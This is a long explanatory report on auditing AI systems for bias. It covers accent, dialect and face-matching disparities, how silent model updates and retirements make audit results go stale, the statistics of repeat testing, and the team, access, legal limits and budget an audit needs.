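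Results about answer quality depend more on how researchers measure it. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models on six accents. When a judge chose the more helpful of two answers, answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of comparisons and lost to every other accent. When the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from larger sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties, so an audit that measured only respectfulness would have missed any bias in helpfulness.

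In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), the order of the answer options mattered more than the speaker. In one set of results for English multiple-choice questions, accuracy was between 78.75% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the options cut accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. Auditors who don't vary the order could easily mistake its effect for a difference between accents.

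*VIBE* (2026) offers a better check on reliability because it repeated its own test on different recordings. The second set had 24 speakers, different first languages and different sentences. The models kept roughly the same ranking from most to least biased, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. In both sets, the differences were largest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. This suggests that accent bias is partly a stable property of a model. But the measure is a distance between sets of answers, so it doesn't show which accent gets worse treatment.

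Visual cues can also affect these judgements. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) paired the same recordings with different faces and found that the direction of the bias differed between English and Korean settings.

### Dialect in writing

Written dialect gives more consistent results than names do. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* (2024) described experiments in which models judged invented criminal trials. The only evidence was a text in African American or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the African American English speakers and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the others.

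German researchers found a similar bias against regional dialects, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*. Dialect texts fared worse even than standard German texts that the researchers had deliberately made messy, so unusual spelling can't be the whole cause. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family. The bias grew when the researchers told the models outright that the writer used a dialect.

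A newer experiment tries to separate race from prestige, which comparing only standard and African American English can't do. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji compared those two varieties with Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning and had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. They used more than half a million scores to measure how strongly the models linked each variety with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady", and found that the stereotypes varied by dialect.

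Orji argues that any difference must come from dialect because the meaning is the same. That is true if "dialect" includes everything that changes with it, but one of those changes is reading level, as in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. The German comparison with messy text partly addresses this problem.

Besides judging the writer, models may serve some users less well. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote to two older OpenAI models in ten varieties of English and found that the models defaulted to the standard varieties. MIT News reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to people who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. The customer service agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested also completed fewer tasks for speakers of African American English.

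Based on these studies, an auditor can reasonably start by guessing that a system treats non-standard language worse than standard language. That guess could be wrong, since different signals of the same race can move a model's advice in opposite directions.

### Face matching

Police use face matching to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known people. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a threshold. A false positive occurs when the unknown person isn't in the database but the software returns someone anyway. The person returned is usually the one at risk, because they may become a suspect.

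*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, which British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, plus some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the person was in the database and no threshold applied, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

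The gaps appeared in 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. These are the false positive rates at each threshold, with the share of true matches found in the last column:

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men | True matches found (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
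| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

At every threshold that produces false positives, the false positive rate is higher for Black people than for white people, but the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is almost 140 times the rate for white people, a difference of 5 percentage points. At 0.70, it is only 4.4 times as high, but the difference is 39 percentage points. The ratio at 0.80 is also unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which may reflect a single false match.

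At a threshold of 0.80, women had a higher false match rate than men overall, 3.8% against 1.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from Black women, so it would be misleading to say the system is worse for women in general. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate, though not significantly, and among white subjects hardly anyone was falsely matched.

A strict threshold removes the false positives, but the gap between racial groups then appears in the share of true matches found. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the true matches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects.

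Who police search for also affects who gets wrongly listed. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the mix of people searched for matched its arrest figures and the threshold were 0.70. Black women would make up 9% of those candidates, although they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The laboratory stresses that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm, but the algorithm clearly contributes to these differences.

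Real searches could produce more false positives than the test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many as the laboratory used. If every comparison had the same small chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 5.5% would rise to 43% in a database only ten times as large. Police photographs from security cameras are also often worse than the test images. But officers check the possible matches before acting, and the laboratory didn't test how many errors they catch.

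The test covers an old version of Cognitec's software, released in 2020 and updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That phrase means little without the threshold and the number of people tested. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences in the old software's false positives too small to be statistically significant.

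Deployers have reasons to prefer a loose setting. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

For live cameras, by contrast, POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25 were correct. That is a good record overall, but ten false alerts are far too few to compare demographic groups. The live system's threshold of 0.6 can't be compared with Cognitec's because each algorithm has its own scale.

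The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested many more algorithms, and its 2019 study found demographic differences in most of those it examined. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST had no records of their ethnicity, so it used their region of birth instead.

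One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Some of this difference comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. The software has more chances to find a lookalike in a larger group. If false matches rise in proportion to a group's size and mostly occur within the group, adjusting for size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. The algorithm may therefore confuse faces within these two groups about equally often, even though the raw rates differ by a factor of ten.

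NIST warns that these rates don't carry over to other databases. It avoids this problem in a separate test that compares two photographs at a time, both of people of the same sex, age group and region. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. Each group's false match rate then shows how well the algorithm tells members of that group apart.

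NIST says that false positives occur even with excellent photographs, and that having too few images of a group in the training data can cause them. Missed matches depend more on how the photo is taken. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person captures the face at an angle. Better cameras could therefore reduce missed matches but would leave most false positives.

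### Which results to expect in a new system

Lower accuracy for groups that the training data covers poorly comes closest to meeting the standard. Independent teams have found it in face matching and speech recognition, and the gap is often large. Poor coverage is a plausible cause, and extra training on speech from the affected groups has reduced the gap. An auditor of any system that processes faces or voices should expect this problem and check which groups the data covers poorly, rather than assume they are the same everywhere.

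An audit will also probably find some gap between groups, since almost every large study found at least one. The gaps did not appear in every model, though. For example, GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference by race or gender in Gao's test.

The direction and size of name effects vary much more across systems. Recent chat models tend to favour Black candidates and women in American interview decisions, but the models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men, and those in the Singapore study ranked men above women. Racial gaps for the same kind of decision have ranged from zero to 12 points. Auditors should test for bias in both directions and shouldn't use a published figure to predict the gap in another tool.

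Published figures are probably too high on average, because researchers and journals have more reason to publish a gap than the lack of one. If a team tests 500 pairs and the two answers differ in a tenth of them, only a gap of about 2.8 percentage points or more will be statistically significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result in the same direction will be at least about 2.8 times too large. This inflation is smaller in studies that report every model they tested, as Gao and colleagues did, than in a paper about one striking case.

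Most of the evidence also comes from English and uses American categories. Gao and colleagues compared only Black people with white people and men with women, as did Wilson and Caliskan. The German, Nigerian and Singaporean studies are useful partly because they show how much changes elsewhere. In India, where a surname can indicate caste, an employer could use the American studies to learn how to build a test, but not to predict which names the tool would favour.

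## How long an audit result stays true

An auditor who tests a tool directly, instead of relying on published figures, gets a result for one tool on one date. That result can go out of date if the provider changes or retires the model, or if the deployer changes the instructions or the cut-off. Either of the deployer's changes can substantially change the gap between groups, as the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks and by Gaebler and colleagues showed. The result can also go out of date if the people the tool assesses change, even when the software stays the same.

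### The same audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models played a venture capitalist and decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The pitches in each comparison differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins, such as French, Han Chinese and Roma. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). In each run, each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model. The three runs took 248,400 calls in total.

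Facchini tested four models in the first round. By the second, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had stopped offering DeepSeek-V3.1 through the access route used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, when the average investment was about €121,000. A year later the premium was €12,966. Nearly all of the decline came from the American universities, where Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629. A bonus for French names, worth roughly €11,000 in 2025, disappeared.

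Both changes are statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But the calls used only 36 names, and one unusual name can shift the result for a whole origin. After Facchini adjusted for this and for the number of tests, no single effect had changed significantly. A joint test of all nine effects found a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), though such tests tend to overstate significance when they cover many effects and few names.

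The preference for elite universities was much more durable. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In the last round, six models each judged six different pitches, and the premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Its size varied a lot between each original model and its successor:

| Provider | Original model | Elite premium | Successor | Elite premium |
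|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 | V4 Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 | Large 2512 | €19,691 |

Only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the comparisons, and it also took a different form. The gap between elite and other founders in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts that funded founders received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias was decreasing.

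Facchini concludes that the bias toward famous universities belongs to the whole class of models, while evidence about any one model goes out of date, and suggests auditing the class. That seems risky for other biases. A preference for famous universities may appear in most training text, but Gao and colleagues found that preferences by race and gender reversed between GPT-3.5 and later models.

The study has one author and covers one task and five providers. Facchini worked out the theory after seeing the first two rounds, and didn't check which gender or origin people associate with the names. University isn't a protected characteristic, and an investor might defend the preference based on it, but the models also favoured women in all 16 runs.

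When Facchini reran each model five weeks later, GPT-4.1's premium hardly moved, which supports the idea that something had changed over the previous year. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, with the same code and settings. Each model was rerun only once, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed something or the model simply varies that much. Either way, a single run gave a poor estimate of the size of the bias.

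### Notice periods, promised and kept

Providers publish how much warning they give before retiring a model. This table sets those promises beside the notice they gave for some recent models:

| Provider | Notice promised for general models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 6 months for GPT-5 and o3 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
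| Anthropic | 60 days | At least 60 days for every retirement it lists |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

Facchini reports that providers missed their own notice deadlines in both cases the study could check, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's retirement on October 14, 2026 and will shut it down on January 14, 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. The wider record is better, since OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full six months and all the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* meet its 60-day promise. But none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular model, and providers can edit their documentation at any time.

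Even a provider that keeps its promise gives far less than a year's warning. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer who had commissioned an audit in September would have seen no error after the switch, because the old name still worked.

Dates can also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's listed it until September.

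Auditors can run the old and new models side by side only until the notice period ends. Of Facchini's four pairs of models, only OpenAI's could be compared on the same day. For the others, a difference in results could come from the new model or from anything else that had changed in a year.

### Changes that nobody announces

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models after release. All nine offer names for specific versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently reaches. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the providers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. In its *Model lifecycle policy*, Mistral warns customers that general names can expose them to silent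 updates and advises them to request a fixed version.

A fixed version is safer, but it may fix only the model's weights. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of one), and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about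 $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two fuller tests.

The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely, and they found no suspected changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

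The method has two drawbacks for a bias audit. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities. Also, an alarm is only a reason to run a paired test, because it doesn't show whether the change affected any group's treatment.

A deployer that runs a model on its own machines avoids most of this. The weights stay the same until the deployer replaces them, and it can keep an old version to retest years later. Choosing a model with public weights isn't enough, because 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models running on someone else's servers. A deployer should also repeat a short test after changing its own software or storing the weights at lower precision, since either can alter the answers.

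### When the people change

An audit of a model run in-house can still go out of date, because the people the model assesses can change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million further operations. Over the whole period, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and readmissions became rarer. Some gaps in performance between groups changed over time, even though the original models stayed the same.

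Davis and colleagues also tried maintaining the models. Software compared predicted risks with actual outcomes across all patients and adjusted a model when the match got worse, which happened two to six times per model. Where gaps between groups had drifted, the adjustments closed some and widened others. The researchers call the study exploratory, and with so many measures, some of the drift is probably due to chance. But the procedure did not check groups separately, so it could not detect when an adjustment widened a gap between them.

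A paired test on saved cases can't detect a change in the patients or applicants, because the saved cases stay the same. To detect one, the auditor has to look at records of recent decisions.

### Telling a change from noise

Suppose an auditor repeats a paired test with 1,960 pairs of résumés, 10% of which get different answers. The standard error of the measured gap is about:

√(d/n) = √(0.10/1,960) = 0.007

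Here d is the share of pairs with different answers and n is the number of pairs, and the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs contains the noise of both, so its standard error is √2 × 0.7 = 1.0 point. The runs must differ by 1.96 × 1.0, or about 2 points, before the auditor can distinguish a change from noise. If the first audit found a gap of 2 points, any second result between 0 and 4 is compatible with no change.

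A test of this size will also miss many real changes. If the gap grew by exactly 2 points, the measured change would fall short of the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that growth, an auditor would need about 3,900 pairs in each run.

Reusing the same résumés makes a change between runs easier to detect, because a résumé that is sensitive to a name in the first run will probably be sensitive in the second. If the results for individual pairs have a correlation of 0.5 between runs, a difference of 1.4 points is enough to detect a change. But a developer who knows which résumés are reused can tune the system to them. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a saved set and a fresh one.

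*RADE* also proposes measuring drift as the share of saved cases whose outcome differs between two versions. If an update changes the decision on 98 of 1,960 résumés, the drift is 5%. Comparing the outcomes shows which cases to inspect, but the percentage doesn't show the direction of the changes. The drift would still be 5% if half the changes moved men from fail to pass and the other half moved women from pass to fail, so a bias audit should count changes in each direction for each group.

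Frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent comparisons a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 46%. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests raises the threshold in the example from 2 points to 2.9. The auditor should also compare each result with the original audit, not only with the previous month's result. A gap that grows by half a point a month would never trigger a month-to-month alarm, but it would grow by 6 points in a year.

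### Annual audits, audits after changes and monitoring

New York City requires a new audit every year. A fixed schedule is easy to budget for and enforce, and it eventually detects gradual changes in the applicants. But a tool can change a week after its audit and stay in use for 51 more weeks under the old result. If changes came at random at the average rate Chauvin's team found, more than half of all endpoints would change at least once in a year.

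Auditing after each change is more closely tied to what makes results go out of date. *Test Before You Deploy*, a 2026 proposal for managing model updates, would automatically block an update until it passes the deployer's tests. This works when the deployer can stay on the old version in the meantime, but deployers couldn't do that when Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash. The deployer also has to know that something has changed.

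Abraham and Bucknall suggest that providers fully re-evaluate a model when its abilities or refusals change greatly, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts measurably, and only log a change to a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter. Logging alone seems too lenient for bias, since a few sentences added to a prompt can widen a gap between groups more than a new model does. A short paired test would be a better minimum for component changes.

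Continuous monitoring can detect unannounced changes if it tracks the right measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that error-counting dashboards miss this kind of drift, because a tool that starts rejecting more women still returns valid answers. Monitoring also covers only the groups and measures chosen beforehand, and the deployer usually runs it, so it lacks an outside auditor's independence.

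These approaches work best together. Inexpensive checks can run every day and trigger a paired test when they find a possible problem, while an outside auditor returns after major changes to the system and at least once a year.

### Re-audit triggers and version records

A re-audit trigger is an event that requires someone to repeat all or part of the audit. The deployer and auditor should agree on the list in advance:

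| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a retirement or redirects a name to another model | A full paired test of the new model, beside the old one if it still runs |
| The provider changes a filter or its infrastructure, or a change alarm goes off | A short paired test, then a full one if the gap seems to have moved |
| The deployer changes the instructions, memory or connected tools | A paired test of the whole system with the new set-up |
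| The deployer changes the cut-off | A recalculation from saved scores |
| Someone retrains or recalibrates the model | Selection and error rates for each group, and a paired test |
| The tool covers a new job, region or language, or the mix of applicants shifts | An analysis of recent decisions, and a paired test with new cases |
| A year passes without any of these | A full audit |

If the deployer wants to change both the model and the instructions, the auditor should test each change separately before testing them together. Otherwise, nobody will know which one changed the gap.

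Good records make the next comparison possible. In the first round, Facchini's software didn't store the name of the model that answered. A year later, billing records supported the identity of three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check GPT-4.1. Facchini had kept the prompt files, however, and could show that they were identical in both years. An auditor should save:

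- the date, the host, the model name requested and the model name returned with each answer, plus any version fingerprint the provider supplies
- the exact prompt, the deployer's instructions, the contents of any memory, and all settings
- the test cases and every raw answer, including unusable ones
- the cut-off and the rules for turning answers into results, such as currency and rounding.

The returned model name is only the provider's claim about which model answered, and Claude Fable 5.1's premium changed while that name stayed the same. Auditors may also be unable to repeat some settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its October 2026 interface, and Google has marked its own for removal. Auditors who relied on a low temperature will have to average repeated answers instead.

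## The people, access, time and money an audit takes

A deployer that repeats its audit every year and after each major change needs a team it can call on each time. The team spends only a small part of its time calculating results, and often far more getting records from companies, working out what they mean, and agreeing on what to test.

### The team

| Role | What this person decides or does | What can go wrong without one |
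|---|---|---|
| Ethicist | Leads the discussion of which harms and groups matter and how large a gap to tolerate | The team measures whatever its software or the law happens to cover |
| Statistician | Chooses the tests and sample sizes, and judges what the data can support | The team mistakes noise for bias, or missing data for fairness |
| Engineer | Recreates the deployer's set-up, runs the tests and saves the answers | The team tests a different system from the one in use |
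| Subject expert, such as a recruiter or nurse | Checks that cases are realistic and that differences between groups are irrelevant to the decision | The team reports a real qualification as a bias |
| Lawyer | Advises on which data the team may collect and which gaps may be unlawful | The team uses group labels it had no right to use |
| Affected people | Describe the harms and help set the limits | The team misses harms that leave no trace in the data |

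Three people can run a narrow audit. A data scientist can be both statistician and engineer if someone else checks the code, an ethicist can also manage the project and run the meetings, and the third person can be the subject expert. The team may need a lawyer for only a few hours. Nobody who built the system or hopes to earn money by repairing it should test it, and no specialist can stand in for the people the system affects.

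The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) describes an error that a statistician would have caught. A company that needed an audit under New York's hiring law had no record of its applicants' sex, so it assumed an even split between men and women for all its selection rates. If women are assumed to be half of both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio is 1.0 regardless of what the tool did.

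Affected people raise problems that comparing error rates between groups can't reveal. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would hide behind the city's fraud model and that its mistakes would be harder to correct, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

### What auditors reported in interviews

Three studies published in 2024 asked auditors about their work. They describe the field as it was in about 2022 and 2023.

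Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Nearly all the auditing work was for private companies. Audits took from a few weeks to more than a year, depending largely on when the client's staff were free and whether the data existed. Many clients couldn't say where their data was or who had made the important design choices. The auditors talked mainly to technical and risk staff, who sometimes resisted hearing from one another, and only a few had approached members of the public. Few auditors had a clear measure of whether an audit had succeeded.

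The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society spoke to 17 practitioners and experts about New York's law. The auditors found the required calculations simple but struggled to get the data. Some employers argued that they couldn't be biased because they didn't record sex or ethnicity.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners, including journalists and government staff, and catalogued 390 tools for auditors. Nearly half the tools, such as statements of principle and checklists, were for setting standards, and only two were for communicating results. None was for cleaning or managing data, although one government auditor said understanding the tables and choosing measures was 90% of the work.

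The studies cover different kinds of auditor but agree about data. Their agreement may be slightly weaker than it looks, because two of the teams recruited partly through their own professional networks and the same people could have taken part in both studies.

Brown reported that missing group labels were still common in 2026. Language models have probably made tests quicker to build, but auditors still depend on vendors to share their records.

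### A process review at AstraZeneca

The drug company AstraZeneca published principles for ethical AI in November 2020. A year later, it hired a professional services firm to check how far its staff followed them. Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the review from the inside and describe it in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

The auditors read documents, questioned managers and developers, and looked closely at selected projects. They didn't examine code or data, or test any model. One employee, asked about assumptions and paperwork, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

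Even so, the review took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full time. The groundwork took longer. About four full-time staff worked on AI governance in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 14,000 hours if each worked 1,800 hours a year, though the audit was only part of their job.

The review had some effect before it began, because managers who knew it was coming explained the principles to their teams. But it couldn't show whether any AI system treated people fairly. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the company to choose the projects. Another company could use that arrangement to hide its worst systems from auditors. Mökander and Floridi didn't try to measure whether the review improved any system, and they disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research.

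### What each kind of access allows

Each kind of access makes different tests possible:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's public model | Run large paired tests with guessed instructions | The deployer's set-up and real decisions |
| The live system, as an ordinary user | Run small paired tests and simulated users | Scores, cut-offs and what staff do with the result |
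| A test copy of the deployer's system | Run large paired tests with the real instructions, memory and cut-off | What happened to real people |
| Decision records with group labels | Calculate selection rates and impact ratios, and error rates if the right answers are known | Why a gap arose |
| The model's probabilities or weights | Detect silent changes, amplify hidden biases and try corrections | How the deployer's staff use the output |

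A contracted auditor should ask for the test copy and the decision records first. An outside auditor usually has only the first two kinds of access. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that limited access can be an advantage, because companies control what insiders see and the outputs are what affect people. That is a good reason to test from outside, but outside testing doesn't replace the records, since only they show how many people a system turned away.

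Outside testing also carries legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data users had donated. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues they feared that breaking a platform's terms of service could lead to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers. The journalist said that launching even one tool took a lot of legal help. Some platforms also make researchers explain their study before granting access, which could give the company time to prepare.

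### When several companies hold the data

An employer may use a vendor's screening tool that runs on another company's language model. The model's provider knows when the model changed, the vendor may hold the scores, and the employer knows whom it interviewed, but perhaps none of them knows the applicants' race.

Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, suggest dividing the work by what each company can know. Providers can't foresee every use of a general model, so they should disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness later on. Deployers are closer to the users, so they should share information about those users and test the system where it is used. This seems sensible, but a deployer can't test properly if its vendor won't cooperate.

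According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, lobbying helped move the duty to commission an audit under New York's law from vendors to employers, although vendors often hold the data. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. AstraZeneca's auditors had the same problem with systems the company had bought, and an employee told them he had tried and failed to get a partner's training data.

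The best time to secure the vendor's cooperation is before buying the tool. The contract can require the vendor to keep decision records, supply a test copy, give notice of changes and answer the auditor's questions by a fixed date. A large employer can probably insist on these terms, but a small one may have to choose a different vendor if the first refuses.

### Legal limits on collecting sensitive traits

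The EU gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health. A law that took effect on July 27, 2026 relaxed the rules on using this data for bias testing, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, may now use such data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, as lawmakers rejected a looser test that the European Commission had proposed.

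Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists further conditions. Synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must restrict reuse, apply strong security, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

A paired test with invented applicants can avoid most of these restrictions because it doesn't use any real person's ethnicity. An analysis of decision records needs real people's ethnicity, and the auditor has a good reason not to use synthetic data, since invented people have no real outcomes to measure. The duty to delete may complicate repeat audits, so the auditor should save the code and the totals for each group, and expect to collect new ethnicity labels next time.

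The new rule names providers and deployers. A firm they hire could presumably work on their behalf, but the rule doesn't appear to give a newspaper or campaign group any right to the data.

Where the law allows it, a deployer can ask applicants for these details on a voluntary form and store the answers where recruiters can't see them. The auditor then gets a file with codes in place of names. For government-run systems, the national statistics office may be able to supply figures for whole groups, as it did in the Dutch study of student grants.

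### Published prices and costs

*How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) gives prices for the audits New York City requires. Langley works for a seller of these audits, Bias Audit USA, which charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. He puts the usual starting price at $1,500 to $2,000 and says that large firms often charge in the low to middle five figures for complicated jobs. Most firms publish no prices, so his market figures are hard to check.

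At $120 an hour, $1,950 pays for about 16 hours. That is enough to check a clean file, calculate the required ratios and write a summary. It isn't enough to chase a vendor for missing records, analyse dozens of jobs separately or design a paired test. Langley also lists estimating applicants' sex or race as an added cost, but New York doesn't accept estimated labels.

Other published figures cover much more than an audit. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 building and testing its welfare model, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city had hoped the model would save €2.4 million a year. Mökander and Floridi quote a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the AI Act, which involves many requirements besides bias, would cost €16,800 to €23,000. Critics considered this estimate too low.

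### Two budgets

The budgets below are for a tool that uses a language model to screen job applicants. Every number of hours, every rate and every price in them is an assumption that a deployer should replace with its own:

- Auditors, subject experts and the deployer's staff cost $120 an hour, lawyers $300, and affected people receive $50.
- A model call uses 2,000 tokens of input at $2 per million and 300 tokens of output at $10 per million, so it costs $0.007.
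- The narrow test compares men's and women's names for one type of job. It uses 1,960 pairs, made from real applications that the deployer supplies, and submits each version three times. That makes 11,760 calls.
- The full audit covers 20 types of job and three protected characteristics, and takes 500,000 calls. The deployer has group labels for most applicants.

| Item | Narrow paired test | Full audit |
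|---|---|---|
| Choosing the decision, groups, measures and limits | 12 hours, $1,440 | 60 hours, $7,200 |
| Paying affected people for their time | 12 hours, $600 | 120 hours, $6,000 |
| Organising meetings with them | Included above | 30 hours, $3,600 |
| Legal advice | 4 hours, $1,200 | 40 hours, $12,000 |
| Obtaining and cleaning decision records | None | 200 hours, $24,000 |
| Analysing the records by job and group | None | 80 hours, $9,600 |
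| Building the pairs and having an expert check them | 50 hours, $6,000 | 120 hours, $14,400 |
| Setting up and running the paired tests | 24 hours, $2,880 | 40 hours, $4,800 |
| Testing with simulated users and long conversations | None | 100 hours, $12,000 |
| Searching for unexpected biases and confirming them | None | 100 hours, $12,000 |
| Analysing the tests, writing the report and outside review | 30 hours, $3,600 | 100 hours, $12,000 |
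| Deployer's staff time | 10 hours, $1,200 | 150 hours, $18,000 |
| Model calls | $82 | $3,500 |
| **Total** | **$17,002** | **$139,100** |

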